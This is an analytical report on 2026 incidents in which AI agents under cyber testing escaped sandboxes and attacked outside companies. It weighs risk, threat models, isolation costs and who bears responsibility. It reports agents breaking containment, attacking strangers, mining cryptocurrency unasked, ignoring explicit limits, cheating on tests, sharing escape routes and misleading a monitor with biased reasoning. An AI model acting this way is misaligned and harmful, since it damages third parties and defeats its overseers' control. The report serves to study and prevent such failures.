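Suppose that somebody leaves the internet connected in 1 of every 1,000 runs, that 2 per cent of agents would attack an outsider if they had access, and that monitoring misses half of the attacks. The chance of harm is

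0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000 runs. Halving any of the three factors halves the result. The chance of access has nothing to do with the model here, because a person made the mistake before the run began. This is roughly what happened in Irregular's environment. At AISI, the chance of access was simply 1.

Now suppose that the network has no stray connections, but 2 per cent of agents try to break out and 1 in 20 of those succeeds. Outside access still occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs. It would be a mistake, however, to assume that 2 per cent of the agents that get out will attack someone. All of them have already broken through a barrier, so they are more likely than average to ignore other boundaries. If half of them would attack, the chance of harm is

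0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025,

or 1 in 4,000 runs. That is 25 times the earlier figure, although outside access is no more common and the monitoring is just as good.

The numbers from the Hugging Face attack fit this pattern. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the forbidden message board (58 per cent) joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5 per cent of all agents joined. Some of this difference must come from opportunity and persuasion, since agents learned of the attack on the board and encouraged each other there to take part. The difference therefore doesn't measure how much more willing the board's users were to begin with.

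When the model can break out on its own, training can reduce the risk at two points. If better training halves both the share of agents that try to break out and the share of escaped agents that attack, the chance of harm falls from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 16,000. In the example with the stray connection, halving the share of agents that would attack cuts the risk only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, because training can't affect whether somebody leaves the internet connected.

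A stronger barrier also helps, but it may reduce total risk by less than it reduces escapes. If it prevents nine in ten escapes, the agents that still get out may be the most persistent and capable ones, and they may also be more likely to do harm.

Monitoring may not be independent of the model's behaviour either. The same biased reasoning that helped Mythos 5 continue its attack also misled the offline monitor. If such reasoning raised the monitor's chance of a miss from 50 to 90 per cent in the escape example, the chance of harm would rise from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 2,200. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions helps because the model's arguments can't mislead it.

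The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but OpenAI's were not. Once one agent had found a way out or working credentials, it could share them with hundreds of others. Properly isolating the agents from one another would limit how far an escape can spread, even if it didn't prevent the escape itself.

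## Should testers have expected an attack from the system under test?

Most of the repairs are based on the assumption that a model may attack the environment it is tested in. If the operators had made that assumption a year earlier, they would probably have blocked outgoing connections and watched the runs live from the start. Lawyers use foreseeability as a test of liability, but engineers can ask more simply whether the evidence available at the time justified the cost of protection.

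### Writing a threat model

An engineer writing a threat model starts by listing the assets, meaning anything whose loss would do serious harm. The engineer then identifies the entry points, where an attacker could interact with the system, and the abilities the attacker might have. The threat model also draws a trust boundary between the parts that may be hostile and the parts that need protection from them, and states which attacks it leaves out. The engineer chooses controls based on this analysis, because every route from an entry point to an asset needs something that blocks an attack or at least reveals it.

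In a simple test, an agent works in a container, a light kind of sandbox that shares the core of its host machine's operating system. The agent attacks a practice target on a private network, installs tools from a package server and sends the flag to a grader. The package server has an internet connection to fetch new software.

An operator who treats the agent as trusted software assumes that all attackers are outside and draws the trust boundary around the whole environment. If the agent is a possible attacker, the boundary moves inward to the container wall.

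| Part of the threat model | Agent as trusted software | Agent as possible attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | The model, the answer key and the results | Also outsiders' systems, other runs, the logs and any passwords on the host |
| Entry points | Login pages and services open to the internet | Everything the container can reach, including the package server, the grader and the host |
| Assumed abilities | An outsider with no account | A command line from the start, the skill of a strong human hacker and thousands of attempts |
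| Controls | Passwords, patches and a firewall against incoming connections | Blocks on outgoing connections, a virtual machine around the container, logs the agent cannot alter, and a live monitor with authority to stop the run |

An operator has reason to protect the package server from the agent only if they don't trust the agent. Such an operator will notice that the agent can reach the server and the server can reach the internet, so an agent that takes over the server can get out of the sandbox. The obvious control is to load the server with packages before the run and then disconnect it from the internet. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, proposed something similar after the Hugging Face attack, telling The Stack that OpenAI's agents should have requested packages from operators outside the sandbox, who would put them in a read-only location.

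An operator can guard against an agent without deciding whether it is malicious. Anthropic already reasoned this way about its products, explaining in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whatever the cause of the attempt. Security companies have also long treated some workloads as hostile. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) notes that technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation, partly to keep malware samples from doing damage elsewhere.

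A threat model that treats the agent as the attacker was available by March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers. Ten of the paper's eleven authors worked at AISI. The attacker has a command line inside a container, usually with full administrator rights there. A human intruder would have to break in to get this access, but an agent's operator grants it by design. The agent is told to escape but not which weakness makes escape possible. It succeeds if it reads a file on the host, and nobody monitors the attempt.

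The threat model excludes both hardware attacks and attempts to persuade the people running the test, and it allows the agent an internet connection. These choices make sense for a benchmark about containers. But four months later, Mythos 5 attacked strangers over a connection that AISI had provided, partly by trying to persuade a maintainer. A threat model for container escapes could not have covered that attack, so AISI also needed one for the whole environment.

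### What was public before July 2026

Some researchers anticipated the problem long before capable agents existed. Marchand and colleagues cite guidelines for containing AI that Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote in 2017. The guidelines listed seven problems to solve, including social engineering and cyberattacks launched from inside a container.

The first well-known case came in 2024, when OpenAI tested its o1 model on a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Marchand and colleagues' account of the system card, the model scanned the network and found that the evaluation host had a misconfigured control interface for Docker, the software that ran the containers. The model used the interface to start its own containers and read protected files, and so obtained the flag by a route the testers had not intended. It attacked only the test's own infrastructure, but the case showed that an agent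 might treat the host as part of the exercise.

A more alarming case came from training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, perhaps a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring, and when the team compared the firewall's time stamps with its training records, it found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

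The agent had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside address that could let someone bypass the firewall. Nobody had asked for either, and the assigned tasks did not require them. This is probably the closest precedent for the summer's incidents, although the paper reports no attack on another organisation. ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) dates the discovery to March 2026, so the case was public by then.

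SandboxEscapeBench, also from March, measured how well agents could escape if they tried. In each of its 18 tasks, the researchers deliberately gave the container a known weakness. The containers run inside virtual machines, so an agent that escapes is still in a second sandbox. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. Each model had five tries at each task.

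OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent. Both did well on the easiest tasks, many of which involved ordinary setup mistakes such as giving a container too many privileges. Both succeeded 40 per cent of the time at difficulty 3 and never at difficulty 4 or 5. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an agent or a human attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

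Newer models did much better within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, escaped at least once on every task. It failed 14 times, all in runs where the sandbox had crashed. If it had the usual five tries at each task, it succeeded in 76 of 90 runs (84 per cent). The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as the earlier ones, so some of the improvement may have come from longer runs. This possibility should not reassure evaluators much, because they often give agents very large budgets too.

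The instructions told the models to escape, so the benchmark measured their ability to do so rather than their inclination. During development, models found four routes to the flag that the designers had not intended, two of which used default login credentials, even though the whole benchmark was built around escape attempts. The benchmark's paper also cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published in 2022 and 2024, that containers alone are generally not a strong security boundary and that testers should use at least a virtual machine.

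Mythos Preview also escaped in one of Anthropic's own tests. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to try, and the researcher in charge learned of its success from an unexpected email. The model also posted details online of what it had done. The AFP report carried by ChinaTechNews omits the instruction to escape, which makes the escape look more spontaneous than it was. But the email was still a warning about containment because, as Gold notes, the model was not supposed to be able to send one.

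The ExploitGym paper came out on 11 May, according to Willison, so the test's purpose was public about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### What came out only afterwards

Two more warnings had appeared by late July. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed the case of the model that posted its benchmark results on GitHub, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The same week, Gold reported that every frontier model AISI had recently tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating on a test doesn't have to involve an attack, but the finding meant that testers could not safely assume an agent would follow the rules.

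Neither report could have helped OpenAI prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended by 13 July. Each operator had different information when its own incident began:

| Attack | Newly public by then | Disclosed only later |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | The 2017 guidelines, the o1 case and official advice on containers | The attack itself, which Anthropic disclosed in September |
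| Three other Claude incidents, from April | The Alibaba case and SandboxEscapeBench; from early April, Mythos Preview's escape | The January attack |
| OpenAI's agents, 8–13 July | The ExploitGym paper | OpenAI's internal warnings since May; the Claude attacks |
| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | OpenAI's disclosures and the finding that all the tested models tried to cheat | The Claude attacks, which Anthropic began to disclose on 30 July |

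Testers lacked a precedent partly because they had not looked for one. Anthropic had the transcript of the January attack, which might have been the most useful warning of all, for about seven months before anyone recognised what it contained. If the company or Irregular had found the attack at the time, they could have checked the environment for stray connections before the other three incidents.

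Practitioners had seen similar behaviour before July. Antani described a 2019 breakout, and Peña described an agent attacking the machine that hosted its exercise. Both accounts come from interviews with Axios in August, so they do not show that AI developers could have read about the problem before July.

Some commentators also called the attack predictable after it had happened. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the evaluation organisation Palisade Research, told AFP that a model seeking "freedom" was almost predictable because internet access helps it pursue its goals. *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) took a similar view a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Toner directs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. Both may be right, but the 2017 guidelines are better evidence that someone could have expected such attacks,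 because they were written without hindsight.

### Was the capability new?

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI calling the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". Its scale probably was unprecedented, since no earlier public case involved hundreds of agents working together to break into another company. Neither o1 nor the Alibaba agent had shown nearly as much skill. Woodward offers a more general version of this defence in The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control*, arguing that traditional software testers could assume that whatever happened inside a test would stay there, but that autonomous agents have made that assumption unsafe.

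The individual skills were less new. Security researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline thought the techniques were old ones that any capable human team would use, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. AI systems had also found zero-days before. Marchand and colleagues mention one that a Google agent found in the database software SQLite in 2024, and 34 that agents found during work on CyberGym in 2025.

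A more basic problem with the defence is that OpenAI was running the test to learn how good its models were at hacking. If a tester doesn't know the upper limit of a model's ability, the environment has to withstand a model near the top of the plausible range. Otherwise, containment is most likely to fail in the runs that produce the most important results.

The security engineer Marius Horatau makes a related criticism in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), which calls the agents' shared package mirror a classic failure of isolation. Browser makers, for instance, assume that an attacker will eventually break a sandbox, so they add further layers to limit the damage. Experts quoted in Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, also blamed poor isolation. One, Martin Boone, thought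 a truly isolated environment should have had no physical connection to the internet.

Origo adds that criticism is easier in hindsight. Warnings chosen after an accident look more persuasive than they did among everything else researchers were reading. Most runs were also harmless, so anyone who expected a particular run to pass without an attack would almost always have been right.

A threat model lists attackers who could do serious harm, even if they rarely try. By April 2026, the public record included an agent that had attacked its test host, another that had opened an unauthorised outside connection without being asked, and a benchmark in which several models escaped from containers. This evidence justified listing the agent under test as a possible attacker, but it wasn't enough to predict an attack on the scale of the one against Hugging Face.

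The novelty defence is stronger for some incidents than for others. It hardly applies to Irregular's environment, because a model needs no new ability to use an open connection. Since the prompts did not limit the search for the flag, even an operator who trusted the models completely had reason to check what they could reach. OpenAI has a better case, at least before it received warnings from its own agents and failed to act on them. AISI has the weakest case. Its staff had written the benchmark, its tests had found widespread cheating, and OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, yet AISI kept its outdated risk judgement.

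### What Anthropic's spring security drive missed

Anthropic had recognised much of the danger by early April, when its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. The company set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, retired some shared internal services and tightened the isolated environments its workloads ran in. It also used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. These are many of the controls a company would adopt if it treated an agent as a possible attacker.

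In August, however, Anthropic admitted that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The admission weakens any claim that nobody could have expected trouble from the models, because Anthropic did expect it but left out the environments where its models ran without cyber safeguards and were told to hack. As the company now says, cyber evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times.

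The choice of which assets to protect may explain the gap. Anthropic worried about attackers stealing its models and agents breaking out of its own systems, and several of the measures protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customer data. A Claude model that attacked an outsider from Irregular's servers threatened neither. If the threat model had included outsiders' systems among the assets, Irregular's environment would have needed the same attention as Anthropic's own.

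### What stricter isolation would cost

Many experts have called for *air-gapping*, which means cutting a test environment off from outside networks. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that this would have been the appropriate setup for OpenAI's test (*OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*). In October, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists signed an open letter asking organisations to air-gap models with hacking abilities by default. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 signatures, and InfoCom's later *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported 499. The signatories accept that some models will need outside access and want an international body to set standards for it.

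Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI also called for air-gapped networks, but doubted that companies would pay for them "until they're forced to". Scott repeats the remark in *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face*, a news brief that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, apparently taking it from *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk*. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* summarises the same TechCrunch article and reports that researchers think the methods for securing tests are largely understood, but that cost and competition discourage their use. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that developers have a strong incentive to avoid security controls unless their competitors have them too.

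Some of the drawbacks of a complete air gap are practical. An agent's commands run in the sandbox, but the model that chooses them usually runs on the developer's servers, so the sandbox needs a connection to those servers. By default, Anthropic's rules for outside testers allow only this connection. A complete air gap would block even that, so the model would have to run inside the isolated network. Ji told Gold that engineers might have to fly to a data centre and plug in. For an outside evaluator such as Irregular to run the test, the developer would have to hand over its model or bring the evaluator to its own site.

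A one-way hardware link, which Keirstead described as standard practice in high-security tests, has a similar limitation. It could bring packages into a sandbox without letting anything out, but it would also prevent a model running elsewhere from getting the results of its commands.

Sealing the test environment also makes the test less realistic. Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, told Insurance Journal that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" and that some may need controlled internet access. Lahav has an interest in this debate because of Irregular's own mistake, but the argument is serious. If a sealed test makes a dangerous model look weak, the developer may release it with too little protection, which would put the public at risk.

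Realism also matters for measuring behaviour. In December, OpenAI said that testers should make environments as realistic as possible because stronger models notice signs of an artificial test and adjust to what they think developers expect. A sealed network with fictional companies gives a model more of these signs. But a copy of the internet can be realistic without any outside connection, so this is mainly a reason to build better simulations.

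Developers are already giving up some tests to keep models isolated. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic said in November it had temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. It kept some web-search tests that need a connection and now monitors them in real time.

The effect of running a test offline depends on what the agents need from the internet. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and a well-stocked package server with no outside connection could meet much of that need. But testers could not see how an agent would research an unfamiliar target or find a new tool halfway through an attack. They could run most attempts offline and save internet access for a few that staff can watch closely. Anthropic now considers internet access for outside tests of unreleased models only where it and the evaluator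 can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

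## Who answers for a testing environment that several organisations share?

A developer and an outside evaluator can stop a dangerous run only if they know which of them is watching it. In Irregular's tests, the two sides apparently did not even share an understanding of whether the machines were online.

The problem also affected a fourth developer, Google, which confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

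### Irregular's tests

Irregular is small compared with its clients. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and it has about 35 employees. Investors valued it at $450 million in 2025.

Irregular gave its own account in August, in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A typical job involves at least thousands of simulated attacks, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. In the exercise Irregular discusses most, the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the fictional company and didn't notice that it matched a real website. The instructions gave the model the name and the internal addresses where it would find its target. Almost every run stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says incidents occurred in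 fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

OpenAI's model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. OpenAI reported that the model exploited a basic vulnerability there and found credentials for operating the site. Meta's model exploited a vulnerability at another company and changed that company's internal systems, according to a person quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

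Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the service of a real company that shared its target's name. In two other runs, it searched the web for the name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them. Google says the model stopped each time it identified that it had reached a real company.

| Developer | How it learned of the problem | Public disclosure (2026) | What it said about the cause |
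|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search of transcripts, 23–24 July | 30 July | A misunderstanding between it and Irregular |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | A misconfigured testing environment |
| Meta | Irregular told it | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Irregular says it told all the developers in late July | 18 September | Not misalignment; Irregular has since changed its testing |

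Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the problem was largely one of managing a supplier, because one faulty environment lay behind all four disclosures. This usefully corrects the impression that four companies had separately lost control of their networks. But the shared fault explains only how the models got online, not why models trained separately by four developers all went on to attack real companies.

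### Misconfiguration or misunderstanding?

The companies' explanations differ on who made the mistake. Meta's wording implies that it was entirely Irregular's. Anthropic also used the word "misconfiguration", but attributed it to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said neither side had known the machines were online.

Lahav later combined the two explanations at a conference in London. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, and said a "misunderstanding due to an error" had left the isolation controls misconfigured for those tests.

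The mistake was Irregular's if it had agreed with the developers on an isolated network and one of its engineers forgot to disconnect it, but both were partly responsible if they had never properly agreed. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each expected the "typically internet-enabled evaluations" to run. If Irregular's tests normally had internet access, someone had to ask for isolation and someone else had to switch it on. Irregular's planned fixes fit this account, since they include a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and agreeing it with the client.

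On the other hand, four developers are unlikely to have had unrelated misunderstandings with the same supplier. The most likely explanation is probably that Irregular's environment had internet access by default and nobody checked this against the prompts, which told Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that they had none. Irregular has not published enough detail to confirm this.

### What remains undisclosed

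Irregular has not said how many incidents there were, who set the network controls or how long the connection was open. The January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 happened in an exercise that Irregular had built. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem about six months later, on 27 July. Lahav said that the fix was straightforward and that the company made it "during the same day where everything happened", which can only mean the day Irregular found out.

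The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports security specialists' criticism of the August post-mortem. Alan Woodward pointed out that Irregular gave three explanations for the clash of names: its staff had missed the real website, the website was obscure, and new websites can appear after an exercise has been designed. Irregular plans to recheck names continuously, which would directly address only the third.

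Irregular also wrote that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic's July incidents came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved a clash of names. The open connection may be their shared root cause, but the model that published a malicious package behaved quite differently from the one that attacked a company with a familiar name.

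The timing of Irregular's statements is also a problem. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined on 7 August to say whether other clients were affected. In the post-mortem, Irregular said it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". A reader would have concluded that the list was complete. But Google had made no public disclosure, and Irregular later said that all the relevant developers had known since late July.

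Irregular presented the delay as respect for its clients' disclosure processes, and its contracts may have required it to keep quiet. The company that knew the most therefore left each client to decide when the public would hear. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google did not think public disclosure was warranted, because the attacks had done the companies no harm. It did inform the three companies, and it notified authorities, as The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports.

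Less is known about Meta's incident than about the others. Two days after Meta disclosed it, Senator Blunt Rochester's office asked the company what isolation standards it applied, whether the task was solvable, who could approve reduced safeguards and whether anyone had watched the tests live. The senator wanted answers by 7 September. Meta promised a full report once it had collected the facts.

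### What each party controlled

An evaluation can involve five kinds of organisation. The easiest way to tell them apart is to compare Irregular's tests with the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the environment.

| Party | Irregular's tests | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, its training and the removal of its safeguards; in Anthropic's case, also the prompt | OpenAI: the same, and the whole testing environment |
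| Outside evaluator | Irregular: the scenario, the fictional names, the machines and the network | None |
| Maker of supporting software | No software flaw reported | JFrog: the code of Artifactory, but not the copy that OpenAI ran |
| Cloud host | Not publicly identified | Modal: the separation between its customers, which held |
| Organisation attacked | Its own passwords, exposed pages and monitoring | Hugging Face: how its servers processed datasets, and its monitoring |

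JFrog had limited control over the Artifactory server because OpenAI hosted its own copy of the software, separate from JFrog's cloud service. OpenAI decided who could log in, what the server could reach and when to restart it. JFrog could fix flaws in the code once somebody had found them, and it worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the patches.

Modal's position was similar. It had to keep the container that the agents took over separate from its other customers' containers, and it did. The customer that controlled the application had put it online without requiring a login, but had no part in OpenAI's test either.

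### Control, knowledge, benefit and cost

The simplest rule is that whoever controls a setting should answer for it, which makes Irregular responsible for the open connection. But a client also has some control over its supplier, because it can refuse to provide a model until the supplier proves that the network is closed. Lahav also named time pressure as a cause. Irregular does not say who sets its short deadlines, but developers preparing a release presumably have a large say in them.

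Knowledge of the model's abilities is a reason to hold the developer more responsible than the other organisations. The developer knows how it trained the model and how earlier versions behaved, even though nobody knows exactly what the model can do before it is tested. Anthropic says its earlier system cards described motivated reasoning and recklessness, the two faults it later saw in the incidents.

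Irregular had useful knowledge because it tested models from several developers. It wrote that most frontier models would have found the real website easy to exploit. An experienced evaluator may therefore know better than any single client what current models can do, while the developer knows more about how its own model tends to behave. If responsibility depends on knowledge, the developer should have to share what it knows before the test. Neither company has published what Anthropic told Irregular.

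Benefit is a different kind of ground for responsibility. In fairness, whoever gains from a risky activity should bear its costs instead of leaving them with strangers. The developer gains most directly from a test, because it learns what protections its model needs and can then release it. Irregular earns fees and reputation. The public also benefits if testing keeps a dangerous model from being released with weak safeguards, and this was the main purpose of testing at AISI, a public body. This public benefit is a reason for governments to share the cost of good testing, but it doesn't justify making a company that happened to share a fictional target's name pay for the damage.

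Who benefits from a test is a poor guide to who should check the network, because a developer can gain a great deal without being able to see the evaluator's firewall. It is a better guide to who should compensate the victims.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. He proposed placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to take precautions. This party is not necessarily the one that behaved worst.

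Suppose it takes an hour to check whether a testing environment is connected to the internet. Irregular could check once for a setup that all four developers use, whereas separate checks by each developer would take four hours. The possible victims could hardly prevent the accident. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 internet addresses in one run, so an extra hour of security work at each would take 9,000 hours, and none of the owners knew that a test was under way. They had good reason to use strong passwords anyway, because criminals scan the internet too, but this doesn't make them responsible for Irregular's network.

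Irregular was almost certainly the party that could most easily have dealt with the internet connection. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), described keeping models offline during tests as a matter of "basic control measures". Other precautions were easier for other parties. Anthropic could have added a sentence to its prompt limiting the search for the flag, and only a developer can retrain its model.

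The party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost also has to recognise the danger. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) therefore asked who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For a routine network check, that is still the evaluator. For the decision to allow internet access so that a test is more realistic, it may be the developer, which knows how much it needs the extra information and how its model behaves. JFrog could correct the flaws in Artifactory at the lowest cost, but OpenAI was better placed to judge the danger of putting that software between hacking agents and the internet.

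| Ground | Irregular's tests | Hugging Face attack | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Irregular for the network; the developers for the models | OpenAI for both | AISI for the network; the developers for the models |
| Knowledge of the model | Mainly the developers; Irregular for what models in general can do | OpenAI | The developers, and AISI from its own research |
| Benefit from the test | The developers, then Irregular | OpenAI | The public, then the developers |
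| Cheapest prevention | Irregular for the open connection; the developers for the models' conduct | OpenAI for isolation; JFrog for the code | AISI for the open connection; the developers for the models' conduct |

All four grounds make OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face attack, apart from the flaws in JFrog's code, because OpenAI held most of the roles. When an outside evaluator is involved, the grounds point to different organisations. A developer can gain the most from a test and know its model best, yet depend on an evaluator with 35 staff to disconnect a cable.

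### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and it did not try to calculate each organisation's share. This was in keeping with a *blameless postmortem*, a review that looks for causes without assigning personal fault. It said that either it or Irregular could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the logs live or reviewed more of the transcripts and network records afterwards.

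Each company has a good practical reason to check as if nobody else will. Suppose two companies check independently for an open connection, and a careful check misses it one time in ten. If both check carefully, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and each misses it four times in ten, both will miss it 16 times in a hundred, which is more often than a single careful check would.

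The principle is a voluntary commitment about repairs, and it does not settle who should compensate the companies that the models attacked. Meta described its own incident as a misconfiguration by Irregular and made no comparable statement in the passages that Willison and the senator's letter quote.

### Rules of engagement

Penetration testers have dealt with shared responsibility for decades. In *penetration testing*, a client pays a team to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. In 2008, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a standard guide, the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues. It recommends that the client and the team agree on written *rules of engagement* before the test. These rules set the test's limits and authorise the team to carry out the listed activities without asking again.

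The guide includes a template in which the parties set out which systems the test team may and may not attack, the schedule, whom to contact and how to handle any data the team obtains. They also decide in advance when to halt the test and what the team should do if it damages something. The leader of the test team and a senior manager of the client both sign, so that each side knows what it has accepted.

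Such a document might have exposed Irregular's problem before the first run. If it had to state whether the machines had internet access, the developer and the evaluator would have had to agree on the answer, and an engineer could have checked it against the network. OpenAI's August plan to review its outside testing covers mostly the same topics, including the scope of a test, requests for internet access, credential handling, stopping conditions and incident reporting.

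These tests differ from ordinary penetration testing in who consents to the risk. A penetration-testing client usually owns the systems at risk and can agree to have them attacked. It also has good reason to set strict limits, since its own business suffers if the test goes wrong. In Irregular's tests, the agreed targets were fictional and the damage fell on outsiders who had not consented. No contract between the developer and the evaluator could have authorised an attack on those outsiders.

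A human tester also knows that breaking the agreement could end their career or get them prosecuted. A model can't sign an agreement or be sued for breaking one, and Mythos 5 sometimes ignored explicit limits. Rules of engagement can settle what the developer and evaluator owe each other, but the two organisations also need technical controls to make the agent comply.

### Institutional responsibility in biosafety

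Biology laboratories also handle things that can harm people outside the laboratory, and their rules put less weight on a contract between two parties. For example, the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* cover research on engineered genetic material at institutions that receive funding for such work from the US National Institutes of Health.

The guidelines make each institution that conducts or sponsors the research responsible for its safety. It must set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. The committee assesses containment, facilities and staff training. For work at the two highest containment levels, the institution must also appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects the laboratories. The scientist in charge of a project also has personal duties, such as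 supervising staff and reporting accidents. The institution must report serious problems to the funder within 30 days, and certain accidents immediately.

Applied to AI, this model would make it harder for a developer and its evaluator to blame each other. The evaluator conducts the test and the developer sponsors it, so both would have to ensure that it was safe. Someone without a stake in the release date would review the environment before the test. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular mentions such a review in its published accounts of the incidents.

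This comparison has its own weaknesses. Biologists usually know roughly how dangerous an organism is before they choose a containment level, and the NIH guidelines sort organisms into four risk groups. Developers, however, run cyber evaluations because they do not yet know how dangerous the model is. Microbes also spread by accident, so containment that is adequate for them may fail against an AI agent that searches for weaknesses and tries one route after another.

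The hazard's location also differs. A laboratory normally keeps the organism it studies on its own premises, whereas in an outside evaluation the model usually runs on the developer's servers and its commands take effect on the evaluator's machines. An inspector would need to visit both sites to see the whole system.

### The duties Anthropic places on evaluators

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It has resumed them under a set of practices, and asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own sandboxes, agents or supporting software, but not to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

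The environment should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model. The evaluator must keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox, where the agent can't steal them, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. That check would probably have exposed the fault at Irregular.

Before a run, the evaluator should also have the model attack its own sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the rehearsal closely. It takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape does no harm. Anthropic advises evaluators to spend a long time on it.

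Evaluators must also confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. Every prompt must contain orders that specify the permitted targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.

Finally, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. It has to know the scope of the exercise because, as Irregular noted in its post-mortem, existing tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test. Justin Elze of the security company TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before offering the service.

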